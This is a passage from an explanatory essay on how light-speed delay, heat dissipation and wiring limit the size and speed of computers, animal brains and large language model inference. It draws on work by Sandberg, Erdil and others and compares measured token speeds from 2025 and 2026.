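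Karp and colleagues also imagined a flat machine made of A100 chips laid edge to edge, with signals travelling at the speed of light. If its hardware were a billion times more powerful for its size, these calculations would run little more than 1,000 times faster. This is because, in the effective-radius model, a flat machine's best time falls with the cube root of its computing density, and the cube root of a billion is 1,000. In a solid machine the best time falls with the fourth root, so the calculations would run only about 180 times faster.

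Existing supercomputers are much further from the limit set by light. Karp and colleagues model the delays in these machines' networks as a signal speed of about a million metres per second, 300 times slower than light. At that speed, the effective radius for a million exchanges would shrink from 181 m to 44 m, and the task would take nearly two minutes.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats an exchange as finished when the first signal arrives, which ignores bandwidth. *Parallel Performance Theory*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Alaska Fairbanks, gives typical Ethernet figures of 50 microseconds for an empty message and 10 nanoseconds for each byte in it. At those rates, a message has to contain 5,000 bytes before sending the data takes as long as the fixed delay. Across the width of the Earth, at the same data rate, it would have to contain over four million bytes.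 The model is therefore fairly accurate for short messages, but it underestimates the delay in a large machine whose regions need to exchange whole memories.

This calculation overstates the total time because it assumes that processors do nothing while they wait. If work and waiting overlapped perfectly, the total time would be the longer of the two instead of their sum, so overlap can at most halve it. In the example with a million exchanges, the time would fall from 1.6 to 0.9 seconds and the effective radius from 181 m to 138 m.

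Overlap also requires each processor to have enough independent tasks to fill the round trip of a request for data, according to *Parametric Estimation of the Ultimate Size of Hypercomputers* (2011). In the machine that paper proposes, a signal's round trip takes about 2.25 microseconds, and each processor needs about 70,000 tasks. A processor with a nanosecond cycle that requested data from the far side of the Earth would need 85 million tasks. Bilardi and Preparata concluded that hiding latency in this way ultimately becomes infeasible. A planet-sized computer could still keep its processors busy with unrelated problems, but that wouldn't solve any one problem sooner.

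The model also omits the large machine's extra fast memory. Karp and colleagues found that a calculation can speed up by more than the increase in hardware, because more of its data fits in memory close to the processors and less has to come from slower storage. A task too big for the compact machine's memory could therefore run more than 1,000 times faster on a machine with 1,000 times the capacity.

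Better algorithms could change the result most, since W and g depend on the method as well as the problem. The usual way of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations, and Fisher's limit on its running time is proportional to n^(3/4). In *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space*, Stout (2024) describes a method that takes time proportional to n^(2/3) on a three-dimensional mesh of n² processors, and proves that no method can improve on that rate. It beats the limit for the usual method because it needs fewer operations, although Stout concedes that its constant factors make it impractical.

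Approximation can save far more. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities and is intractable in the worst case. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length. Liu and colleagues suggest replacing serial problems with coarser ones that need fewer steps, for example by limiting how far ahead a system plans.

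Each part of a large machine could also predict a distant region's result and carry on without waiting, redoing the work only if the prediction was wrong. If 99 percent of the predictions were right, the machine would have to stop for only about 10,000 of a task's million global exchanges. Ignoring the time spent on repeated work, the effective radius would grow from 181 m to 570 m, and the task would finish in about a thirtieth of the time. An Earth-sized machine would speed up even more, from 12 hours to 7 minutes, but the machine with a radius of 570 m would still finish sooner, in 51 milliseconds.

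## What heat and wiring do to large machines and large brains

How much a machine gains from size depends on whether its capacity grows with its volume or only with its surface area. Heat limits capacity by surface area, because a machine produces heat throughout its interior but loses it only at the surface. Wiring also reduces the gain from size, because parts that are farther apart need longer links, which take up space that processors could fill. Small machines have a heat problem too, because the faster they run, the more heat they produce per cubic metre.

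### How large a machine can be without a coolant

The simplest case is a solid sphere in empty space that loses heat only by glowing. Suppose it produces P watts in every cubic metre and spreads the heat evenly through its interior. Each square metre of a surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8. The temperature is steady when the sphere radiates as much heat as it produces:

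(4/3)πR³P = 4πR²σT⁴, and therefore R = 3σT⁴/P.

In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg applied this formula at 3,600 K, above which he expected any molecular material to melt. The table also includes 373 K, the boiling point of water, which is closer to what present chips can withstand.

| Hardware | Heat per cubic metre | Largest radius at 3,600 K | Largest radius at 373 K |
|---|---|---|---|
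| Present chips | 100 million watts | 29 cm | 0.03 mm |
| Quantum-dot logic | 61,787 watts | 462 m | 5 cm |
| Human brain | 14,300 watts | 2 km | 23 cm |

Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor islands that can represent a bit by the position of their electrons. Sandberg rounded the radius of a machine built from them to 470 m. For chips, he took a heat output of 100 watts per square centimetre and treated it as 100 watts per cubic centimetre.

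A machine that tolerates heat can be much larger. If each cubic metre performs C operations per second, the whole sphere performs

(4/3)πR³C = 36πσ³T¹²C/P³

operations per second. (Sandberg gave the constant as 108π, which is three times too large.) Doubling the temperature would allow 4,096 times as much computation, provided that P stayed the same.

The same formula limits fast minds. As a rough illustration, suppose a machine uses as much energy per operation as the brain, which runs on 20 watts. A copy running s times as fast as a human uses 20 × s watts, and its radius can't exceed 15,000/s km if light has to cross it once per integration time. At 373 K, a sphere that size can radiate enough heat only if s is below about 540,000. Heat would therefore limit the room-sized mind to roughly half of its million-fold speed.

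Adding hardware lowers the speed limit further, by a factor equal to the cube root of the increase, so a sphere containing a thousand brains' worth could run at most 54,000 times faster than a human. It would still do a hundred times as much total work as one brain's worth running at its own limit. An Earth-sized sphere running at 2.4 times human pace could power about 10^16 brains' worth of hardware, although it has room for nearly 10^24.

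### Landauer's limit and reversible computing

More efficient hardware lowers P, but any machine that erases information must produce some heat. Before a machine erases a bit, the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it can only be 0. The number of possible states has halved, and the second law of thermodynamics requires a matching increase in disorder somewhere else, usually as heat. The minimum, known as Landauer's limit, is

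kT ln 2 joules per bit,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23. This comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature and about a hundredth of that at 3 K, the temperature of the background radiation in space.

These amounts are tiny, but they add up in a dense, fast machine. The 10-micrometre-wide diamond sphere from the discussion of compact machines would hold 10^14 bits and could change each of them 10^15 times per second. If every change erased a bit at room temperature, the sphere would produce 290 megawatts of heat. Even at 3,600 K, it could radiate only 0.003 watts.

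A colder machine needs less energy for each erasure, but refrigerating it uses up the difference. One participant in the LessWrong debates pointed out that cooling a computer to a tenth of its surroundings' temperature cuts the minimum heat to a tenth, but pumping that heat out takes nine times as much energy as the heat itself, so the total is unchanged. Only a machine that is already in a cold place, such as deep space, uses less energy overall.

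Erasing information produces heat, which reversible computing avoids by not erasing anything. A step is logically reversible if its output determines its input. Adding 3 and 5 and keeping only the 8 is irreversible, because 8 could also have come from 2 and 6. If the machine keeps the 3 along with the 8, it can recover the 5. Sandberg cites a proof that any computation has a reversible version that takes longer only by a constant factor and needs somewhat more memory.

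But even a reversible machine has to erase some information. Correcting an error is irreversible, because several faulty states have to become the same correct one. A machine that observes the outside world also takes in information, and it may never be able to reverse that step.

The error rate can therefore limit the size of a reversible machine. Sandberg cites Drexler's estimate that molecular memory could store about 5 × 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre. If cosmic rays or faults flip one bit in a million each second, a rate Sandberg uses in an example, correcting the errors at room temperature produces at least 14 watts of heat per cubic metre. Without a coolant, the memory could have a radius of only about 96 m. At one error per trillion bits each second, the maximum radius would be 96,000 km, much larger than the Earth's.

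### Slower parts and a larger machine

Reversible circuits waste less energy per operation when they run more slowly. At half speed, each operation wastes half as much energy and there are half as many operations per second, so the circuit produces a quarter as much heat per second. In general, cutting the heat per cubic metre to a fraction f requires running the parts at √f of their original speed.

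Since the largest radius is proportional to 1/P, it grows by a factor of 1/f. The volume grows by 1/f³, each part runs at √f of its old speed, and the total work per second changes by

√f/f³ = f^-2.5.

Sandberg applied this to the quantum-dot machine. Slowing its parts to about 3 percent of full speed cuts the heat to a thousandth, so the machine can have a radius of 462 km instead of 462 m. The larger machine performs about 32 million times as many operations per second as the smaller one.

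However, the machine becomes less unified. Its cycle is 32 times longer, so a region whose parts stay in step can be 32 times wider. But the machine is 1,000 times wider, so it contains about 32,000 times as many of these regions. Its delay ratio rises 32-fold, and a serial task inside one region takes 32 times longer.

Heat is therefore a reason to build a large, slow machine when total computation matters most. The extra computation is useful only if it can be divided among regions that become less synchronized as the machine grows.

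### Pumps, pipes and the dispute over brain efficiency

Present computers don't rely on glowing. They pass their heat to air or water, which carries it away, and a machine in space could pump coolant to radiators much larger than its own surface. Sandberg modelled the space this requires. If a machine contains a volume V of heat-producing hardware, and each square metre of pipe can carry X watts, then pipes with a total cross-section of PV/X have to pass through its surface. Each new layer of the machine can use only the remaining area for hardware:

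dV/dR = 4πR² − PV/X.

For a large machine, V approaches 4πR²X/P, so capacity again grows with surface area. Sandberg took X as about 100,000 watts. At that value, a quantum-dot machine with a radius of one kilometre could use only about 0.5 percent of its volume for hardware. (Sandberg printed 0.1 percent, but his formula gives about 0.5.) If the machine ran at 3 percent of full speed, it could use 86 percent of its volume.

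On the same assumptions, a room-sized machine with a radius of 15 m could hold 2.8 cubic metres of present chips, which would produce 280 megawatts of heat, 14 times what the million-fold mind needs at the brain's efficiency. So with a good coolant and somewhere to put the heat, the compact machine can run at full speed.

Cannell and his critics argued about heat while debating whether the brain is close to the limits of efficiency. He estimated that a brain running at gigahertz speeds would produce roughly 10 megawatts of heat and that its surface would become hotter than the Sun's. A brain-sized sphere would have to reach about 7,300 K to radiate that much. A critic replied that the formula for radiated heat is irrelevant because brains and chips lose heat by contact with something cooler. Blood is at most about 2.5 degrees cooler than the brain, and liquid nitrogen could provide a temperature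 difference a hundred times larger. Cannell said he had used the formula only to show how hot a machine would become without a coolant.

They also disagreed about whether a smaller machine is harder to cool. According to the critic, halving a machine's width halves the length of every wire and therefore the power. The surface shrinks to a quarter, so twice as much heat passes through each square metre. But the heat has only half as far to travel, which doubles the temperature gradient, so the machine stays at the same temperature.

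Cannell answered that this covers only the wires. The energy that synapses use for computation would not shrink with the brain, so four times as much heat from it would pass through each square metre. He added that designers keep logic chips flat so they can remove heat from a large area, even though a solid block would have shorter connections. Memory produces less heat, so manufacturers already stack it in layers.

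Cannell's reply is convincing for hardware that spends much of its energy on computation. It implies that small machines are harder to cool but doesn't establish a minimum size, and he conceded that this point was not central to his case. He thought the brain was 10 to 100 times larger than physics requires, partly because it needs cooling. His critic drew the opposite lesson for AI, arguing that a limit on how much heat blood can remove needn't apply to an engineered machine.

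### Wiring in a planet-sized machine

Zeus, Sandberg's planet-sized machine, would limit its heat by running cold and almost entirely reversibly. Sandberg imagined it as a sphere of diamond-like material with 1.8 times Earth's mass, powered by fusion reactors outside it. At 4 K, its surface could radiate about ten billion watts into space, enough to remove the heat from 2.6 × 10^32 bit erasures per second.

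This total, divided among the roughly 5 × 10^28 nodes that fit by his dimensions, allows each node to erase about 5,000 bits per second. Each node runs a trillion cycles per second, so it can erase only one bit every 200 million cycles. If Zeus were warmed to room temperature, its surface could support about 600,000 times as many erasures, but it would need more than twice the power the Earth receives from the Sun.

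The links are a bigger obstacle. Each node is 0.3 mm wide and has 100 links, of which one, on average, is long. Two nodes share each link, so the design has half a long link per node. Sandberg gave each link a cross-section of 10^-14 square metres, the area of a square 0.1 micrometres on each side. An average long link is about 12,000 km long, so half of one takes up 6 × 10^-8 cubic metres, about 2,200 times the volume of a node.

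Links therefore fill more than 99.9 percent of Zeus. Sandberg put the nodes in a cortex-like surface layer only 1,350 m thick. Each link is still very thin, with about a millionth of the cross-section of an ordinary optical fibre, which is an eighth of a millimetre wide.

Each node's links take up space proportional to the machine's radius. In a sphere of the same design with a radius of about 4 km, links and nodes would take up equal space. Beyond that size, the number of nodes grows only with the square of the radius. Wiring then limits capacity to growing in proportion to surface area, as heat does, even if the machine produces no heat.

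A better topology would shorten the wiring but still leave little room for processors. If the long links followed Kleinberg's rule, with their lengths spread evenly over all scales, their average length would fall to roughly 700 km, but they would still fill about 99 percent of the machine. To recover most of the volume for processors, a designer would have to give distant regions far fewer links per node, which works only if those regions seldom need each other's data.

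### Thick fibres and slow signals in the brain

Brains face the same conflict on a much smaller scale. Grey matter contains most of the cortex's cell bodies and local connections, while white matter contains the long fibres, or axons, that join distant regions. *White Matter Plasticity in the Adult Brain* reports that white matter makes up about half of the human brain's volume and that its insulated fibres would stretch about 160,000 km end to end.

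As brains get larger, white matter increases faster than grey matter. In *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, Zhang and Sejnowski assumed that the cortex is locally uniform and that its long fibres are compactly arranged. They derived that white matter volume grows as a power of grey matter volume, with an exponent of 4/3, less a small correction. Ten times as much grey matter would then need about 20 times as much white matter. Sandberg's reasoning gives the same exponent for a machine whose nodes still fill most of its space, because the number of long links grows with the machine's volume and their length grows with its radius.

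Nerve signals are also slow enough for delays to matter over a few centimetres. According to *Mechanosensitive Piezo1 channel*, a fatty insulating layer called myelin raises their speed from under 1 metre per second to 50–100. Thicker fibres carry signals faster too. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* (Liewald, Miller and colleagues, 2014) reports fibres from 0.16 to 9 micrometres thick in human brains. *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* finds that long fibres are usually thicker and have more myelin than short ones.

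Faster nerve fibres take up more space, because signal speed in a fibre with myelin is roughly proportional to the fibre's thickness. If a brain doubles in every dimension, a fibre that crosses it must be twice as long, and it must also be twice as thick to deliver its signal in the same time. The fibre then takes up eight times the volume. The brain's volume has also grown eightfold, so it can't add more of these fibres without giving them a larger share of its space.

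Large brains appear to compromise by speeding up only some of their fibres. *Functional Trade-Offs in White Matter Axonal Scaling* (Wang, Shultz and colleagues, 2008) compared mammals from shrews to whales and found that the white matter of larger brains contains more thick, fast fibres. The fastest carry signals across the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds. But according to *Difference in axon diameter and myelin thickness*, most fibres are about equally thin in all species, and the thicker minority doesn't fully make up for the longer distances.

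A few fast fibres may be enough to keep distant brain regions synchronized. *Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks* notes that the frequencies of many brain rhythms don't depend on brain size, and describes a proposal that thicker, better insulated fibres make this possible. Most signals still travel slowly, so even synchronized regions may lack up-to-date information from one another.

### Delay between the hemispheres

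The two halves of the human brain may do different jobs because most of the fibres joining them are slow. Ringo and colleagues (1994), in *Time is of the essence*, noted that most of these fibres are less than a micrometre thick. They estimated that a signal takes more than 25 milliseconds to travel one way between the temporal lobes along a fibre of average size.

One crossing between the hemispheres may not matter much, but a calculation that needs ten before it settles on an answer will take at least a quarter of a second. The few thick fibres are faster but can't carry enough detail. The brain could avoid the delay by keeping all the circuits for a detailed, urgent task in one hemisphere, just as a machine could run a serial task in its compact core. Tasks that share circuits would then cluster in the same hemisphere.

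The explanation remains a conjecture. *How axon and dendrite branching are guided* makes a similar suggestion based on a model in which neurons in larger animals have longer delays, but the model doesn't test whether delay caused the specialisation. Ringo and colleagues predicted that elephants and whales, with their larger brains, would also have highly specialised hemispheres.

*Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) cites studies of dolphins and belugas that sleep with one hemisphere at a time, and of belugas that move their eyes independently. These observations show that the hemispheres can work separately, but not that each has its own specialities. Sleeping with half the brain may have evolved because these animals have to surface to breathe.

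### Did large brains stop at the same size?

In 2010, Cannell used animal brains as evidence against very large minds. He wrote that human, elephant and whale brains had all stopped growing at about the same size. A bigger brain would add little to a whale's energy needs, so he inferred that longer delays had cancelled the benefit of more memory. The measurements below test whether the brains did stop at about the same size.

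| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 1.4 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Northern minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3.1 to 4.6 kg | no count | 37 billion or about 3 billion (disputed) |
| African elephant | about 4.5 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Sperm whale | 8 to 10 kg | no count | no count |

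Cannell's claim is wrong if brains are compared by mass, since the sperm whale's brain is about six or seven times as heavy as a human's. The claim looks better if they are compared by width, which determines delay, because a brain of the same shape with seven times the mass is less than twice as wide.

Size is also a poor guide to how many neurons a brain has. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found that 97.5 percent of the African elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The elephant's cortex has twice the volume of a human's but only a third as many neurons, according to the review *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*.

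Researchers disagree about how many neurons whales have in the cortex. Mortensen and colleagues examined ten pilot whales by stereology, counting cells in small tissue samples and scaling up. They counted about 200 neurons per animal and estimated an average of 37.2 billion in the cortex, almost twice their figure for humans.

In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025), Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues ground up half of one whale's brain, block by block, into uniform suspensions of cell nuclei, counted the nuclei in samples and doubled the totals. They found 3.2 billion neurons in the cortex, whereas an earlier stereology study of the species had found 12.8 billion. They argue that the earlier studies sampled too little tissue. Their group had already predicted only about 3 billion for the pilot whale.

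The minke count comes from a single animal, so it can't establish the figure for pilot whales. But the two methods give counts that differ fourfold for the same species, which is too much to attribute to ordinary variation between animals. If the lower counts are right, whales evolved heavy brains with fewer cortical neurons than a great ape has.

Brains could have stopped growing for reasons other than delay, which undermines Cannell's explanation. Across the non-primate mammals compared by Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, brain mass grows with the number of neurons to the power 1.29, so ten times as many neurons need nearly 20 times the mass. Among primates the exponent is 1.13, and the same increase needs about 13 times the mass. A species whose neurons grow larger as its brain expands gains fewer neurons from each additional gram, even if delay has no effect.

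Whales may also have needed large brains for warmth. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues describe the hypothesis that whale brains grew in response to cooling oceans, since an animal loses heat about 90 times faster in water than in air at the same temperature. If so, the size of whale brains is weak evidence of how much computation a large brain can do. Other researchers think that complex social lives drove the growth.

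The human cortex is smaller than an elephant's but has more neurons, and nobody has shown that those neurons run much faster. The comparison supports judging a mind's size by its number of working parts instead of its volume, but it doesn't show that small, fast minds beat large, slow ones.

### From nerves to light

Light travels about three million times faster than the brain's fastest signals, so a machine whose parts ran no faster than neurons could be as wide as the Moon and still match the brain's speed.

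Brains also have constraints that an engineer can avoid. They have to grow from cells, run on food and, in humans, fit through the birth canal. A long nerve fibre has to be thicker or better insulated to carry signals faster, whereas light travels about as fast through a thin optical fibre as through a thick one. One optical fibre can also carry many signals at once on different wavelengths, so machines may need much less volume for their links than brains do.

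The link between delay and specialisation may still carry over, because it depends on how many cycles a signal takes to cross the system, not on the width of the brain. At light speed, a signal would take about four cycles to cross an Earth-sized machine with the brain's 10-millisecond cycle, and nearly seven to cross a two-metre rack of processors with nanosecond cycles. There is therefore already more reason to keep closely connected work in one place in the rack than in the brain.

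## How distance limits a single AI model today

The conflict between size and speed can be measured in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on racks of chips. A larger model usually gives better answers, but it needs more chips, and those chips may have to exchange results hundreds of times for every word.

### How a model writes one token

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It therefore can't start on the hundredth token until it has picked the ninety-ninth.

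A large model has roughly 100 layers, which must run in order because each works on the output of the one before. Most of a layer's work is multiplying the numbers that represent the text by large tables of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. With two of these multiplications per layer, generating a single token takes about 200 steps in a row.

Large models don't fit on one chip, so they are split across several. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 405 GB at one byte each, while NVIDIA's H100 chip holds 80 GB. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds some of the layers and passes its output to the next chip. This needs few exchanges, but only one chip at a time works on a given user's token, so adding chips doesn't make the user's answer arrive sooner. In tensor parallelism, every chip holds a slice of every layer. All the chips work on the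 same token at once, but each calculates only part of every sum, so they must add up their parts before the next multiplication. This addition, called an all-reduce, is a global exchange.

Suppose a model has 100 layers with two exchanges each, and light has to cross the machine once per exchange. The table shows how these 200 crossings limit the model's output speed.

| Width of the machine | Wait per exchange | Wait per token | Most tokens per second |
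|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 33 nanoseconds | 6.7 microseconds | 150,000 |
| 1 km | 3.3 microseconds | 0.67 milliseconds | 1,500 |
| 100 km | 0.33 milliseconds | 67 milliseconds | 15 |
| 1,000 km | 3.3 milliseconds | 0.67 seconds | 1.5 |
| 12,740 km (the Earth) | 42 milliseconds | 8.5 seconds | 0.12 |

Distance slows a pipeline far less. If one site held the first 50 layers and a site 1,000 km away held the rest, each token would need only one round trip. That takes 6.7 milliseconds, which allows 150 tokens per second instead of 1.5. Each site would be idle about half the time unless it also served other users.

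### Measured speeds in 2025 and 2026

A machine a few kilometres wide that needed 200 exchanges per token could not produce tokens as quickly as the fastest services already do. In May 2025, Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, published speeds for Llama 4 Maverick measured by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The model ran at 2,522 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, 1,038 on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and 54 on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

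Later speed figures cover models of very different sizes. Miller (2026), in *Cerebras Systems Unveils Groundbreaking AI Performance Benchmark*, gives 981 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights. That is 6.7 times the speed of the best service using ordinary AI chips. vLLM, an open-source project for running models, reports 230 tokens per second for DeepSeek V3.2, more than four times what most providers achieve. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's figure of over 1,200 for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark and reports that the start-up Taalas serves the small model Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000. NVIDIA cites an Artificial Analysis measurement of 3,431 for Gemma 4 31B on its Groq 3 LPX hardware.

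The last column of the table gives the width at which light's travel time alone would limit a model with 200 exchanges per token to the same speed.

| Model | Weights | Hardware or provider | Tokens per second | Equivalent width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Taalas | 17,000 | 88 m |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 440 m |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | Cerebras | 2,522 | 590 m |
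| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | NVIDIA Blackwell | 1,038 | 1.4 km |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | Cerebras | 981 | 1.5 km |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | vLLM deployment | 230 | 6.5 km |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | Microsoft Azure | 54 | 28 km |

Most of these figures come from companies promoting their own products, although Artificial Analysis made several of the measurements. The figures also depend on how many users share the hardware, since a provider can lower its costs by making each user wait longer. The total number of weights is only a rough guide to speed because Maverick, Kimi and DeepSeek use a small fraction of their weights for each token.

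### Memory and synchronisation

Real machines are much smaller than the distance light could travel during their communication delays, so most of the delay doesn't come from the speed of light. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, put an all-reduce among eight chips in one box at about 10 microseconds, in which time light travels 3 km. If each token requires 200 of these exchanges, they take 2 milliseconds, which limits output to 500 tokens per second even if the chips do everything else instantly.

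Reading from memory causes another delay. To produce a token for a single user, a chip has to read each weight it needs from memory and use it once. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this leaves the arithmetic units idle much of the time. Reading 140 GB of weights at an H100's top rate of 3.35 TB per second takes 42 milliseconds. Splitting a model across more chips speeds up the reading but adds exchanges between chips.

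Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculated where this trade-off is best. His simplest model gives the time per token as

2(√N − 1)Lrh + M/(NB),

where N is the number of chips, L the number of layers, r the exchanges per layer and h the time for one hop between chips. M is the size of the weights in bytes, and B is the number of bytes each chip can read per second. The first term is waiting and the second is reading. Waiting grows only with the square root of N because each table of weights is cut into both rows and columns, so only about √N chips take part in any one sum.

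The total is smallest when

N^(3/2) = M/(LrhB).

For Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and 140 GB of weights, Erdil assumed four exchanges per layer and hops of one microsecond. On these assumptions, output peaks at 234 tokens per second with 26 H100 chips. For each token, the chips spend about 1.6 milliseconds reading weights and 2.6 waiting for data from each other. With four times as many chips, reading would take 0.4 milliseconds, but waiting would take 5.9, and output would fall to about 160 tokens per second. This optimum is the effective radius from the theory of parallel computing, measured in chips instead of metres.

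For large models, the shortest possible time per token is roughly proportional to (Lrh)^(2/3)(M/B)^(1/3). Eight times faster memory would therefore double the speed, while eight times faster exchanges would quadruple it. Erdil concluded that network latency limits large-scale text generation more than memory bandwidth does.

His model also predicts that bigger AI models take longer to produce each token, even on the best number of chips. If designers add layers at the usual rate as models grow, the time per token rises with about the square root of the number of weights. Published timings for three versions of Google's PaLM model fit this closely. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token, so the largest took eight times as long as the smallest, with 67 times as many weights.

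Better chips have raised the maximum speed less than one might expect from their computing power. In a more detailed model, Erdil estimated that NVIDIA's V100 could run Llama 3 70B at up to 105 tokens per second, and the H100, two generations later, at up to 152. Much of the benefit was in needing fewer chips, as the number that gave the highest speed fell from 102 to 24.

*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA, is more favourable to large clusters because it assumes faster exchanges. It estimates that Llama 3 405B would run at 86 tokens per second on eight chips and 776 on 128, which is nine times the speed with sixteen times as many chips. The larger group is faster even though the study assumes that each exchange takes 1.5 microseconds there, compared with 0.2 in the smaller group.

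They also calculated that exchanges must take about one microsecond for much faster memory to be worthwhile. Light travels 300 m in a microsecond, so a machine that meets this target can't be wider than that, however good its electronics are. On their figures, hardware can exceed 2,000 tokens per second for each user, but reaching 10,000 requires smaller models, shorter texts or better algorithms. The measured speed of 17,000 is consistent with this because the model has only eight billion weights.

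The most compact hardware is fast partly because it keeps weights next to the circuits that use them. In the same study, a hypothetical wafer-sized processor reads its memory 560 times faster than one ordinary AI chip but holds only 11 GB, compared with the chip's 96 GB. A large model would need many such wafers, and sending data between them would again cause delays.

Waiting limits speed even when a model runs on a single chip. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models with seven to eight billion weights on four NVIDIA chips. On one test, the slowest chip, the L4, reached 81 percent of the speed its memory should allow, while the H100 reached 27 percent. Chen attributed the gap to the time the main processor takes to launch each small calculation. Removing most of that overhead made the H100 run 1.26 times as fast. That would still be only about a third of the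 speed its memory should allow, so launch overhead can't explain the whole gap.

### Reducing the number of exchanges

Engineers can also speed up a model by changing its algorithm so that it waits less often. A standard layer processes the relations between tokens, then passes the result through a second block of calculations. Google's PaLM did both at once, which can reduce the exchanges per layer from four to two. A model with fewer but wider layers also waits less, although this may affect its quality.

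Speculative decoding reduces the number of passes through the large model. A small, fast model proposes several tokens, and the large one checks them in a single pass. It accepts or rejects each token by a rule that keeps the probabilities of the final text exactly the same as if the large model had worked alone. If each token has an 80 percent chance of being accepted and the small model proposes four at a time, Erdil's formula gives about three tokens per pass.

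At that rate, the 1,000 km machine would wait about 0.23 seconds per token instead of 0.67, if the small model ran at one site and took negligible time. Speculative decoding is a working version of the idea that distant parts of a large machine could predict each other's results and check them later. Erdil estimated that it doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B on ordinary clusters at about the same cost per token.

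### Clock speed and speed of thought

Forecasts of very fast minds often start from the speed of individual components. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book derives its 10,000-fold speed estimate by dividing a billion transistor operations per second by 1,000 operations per neural spike, then by 100 spikes per second.

Erdil (2024) had criticised such comparisons a year earlier in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. A chip does almost nothing useful in a single clock cycle, which lasts about a nanosecond. On NVIDIA's A100, even fetching data from the nearest cache takes about 30 cycles. Any matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or 6,300 cycles, and one that uses the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A model that performs 200 of these efficient multiplications in a row needs 20 milliseconds per token, or 28 million cycles, so it writes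 50 tokens per second.

Services have since exceeded 50 tokens per second twentyfold or more without a comparable rise in clock speed. This supports Erdil's view that clock speed doesn't determine how fast a model runs, but it also shows that the earlier figure reflected the limits of the hardware and software of the time. The essay *llms can be faster* likewise argues that the slow output of familiar chatbots is a poor guide to how fast a human-level AI could run.

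Tokens per second are also hard to convert into human speed. If human thought amounts to about ten tokens per second, as some forecasters assume, a model that writes 1,000 is a hundred times faster. A 10,000-fold speed-up would require 100,000 tokens per second. With 200 exchanges per token, each exchange could take at most 50 nanoseconds, so the machine could be no more than 15 m wide. At a million times human speed, it could be only 15 cm wide. These limits apply to a mind built like today's language models. A design with fewer exchanges per token could be larger.

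Defenders of the book's estimate reply that it concerns what hardware could do, and that one step may use many transistors at once. A multiplication takes only about eight clock cycles, so 1,000 cycles could be enough for a spike if dedicated circuits did most of the work in parallel. In the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an AI chip engineer proposed a machine with a separate multiplier for every connection in a network. For a model with 175 billion weights, the machine would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, but he thought it could run more than a million times faster than the brain.

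Another participant objected that size would then limit speed. A brain-scale network with 10^15 multipliers would cover about 2 square kilometres. Light takes a few microseconds to cross that area, which limits any clock shared by the whole machine to about 300 kilohertz. That is about 300 times the brain's rate of roughly one kilohertz. The engineer answered that each layer could have its own cluster of chips, so signals wouldn't have to cross the whole machine at every step.

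Both arguments have some force. As a rough illustration, suppose the brain does the equivalent of 187 layers of processing (the engineer's number) in a 300-millisecond reaction. Each layer would occupy a square about 100 m wide, which light crosses in a third of a microsecond. All 187 crossings would take about 60 microseconds, so the machine could react about 5,000 times faster than a person. That is far below a million but close to the 10,000-fold speed-up that Yudkowsky and Soares derived from transistor rates. Stacking the chips would shorten the distances but make the heat harder to remove.

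Erdil preferred to compare minds by throughput, the total number of operations per second. He estimated that the brain performs about 10^15, roughly as many as an H100, and could run the language models of 2024 at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. He concluded that those models didn't think faster than people in any meaningful sense, although they were much better at parallel work. But throughput doesn't determine how soon a machine finishes a serial task.

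### Why training tolerates more distance

The main stage of training is less sensitive to delay because the text already exists. The model predicts every token in a large batch of text, compares its predictions with the real tokens and adjusts its weights. It doesn't have to write one token before predicting the next, so the chips can process millions at once. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cited Falcon-180B, which was trained on batches of about four million tokens. One matrix multiplication took a chip about a millisecond, so a few microseconds of delay made little difference.

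Distant sites can also divide the training batch instead of the model, a method called data parallelism. Each site holds a complete copy of the model, works on its share of the text and averages its proposed adjustments with those of the other sites. The sites need only one exchange for every four million tokens, while the machine in the earlier example needs 200 exchanges to write a single token. If a training step takes 10 seconds, a round trip over 1,000 km lengthens it by less than a thousandth.

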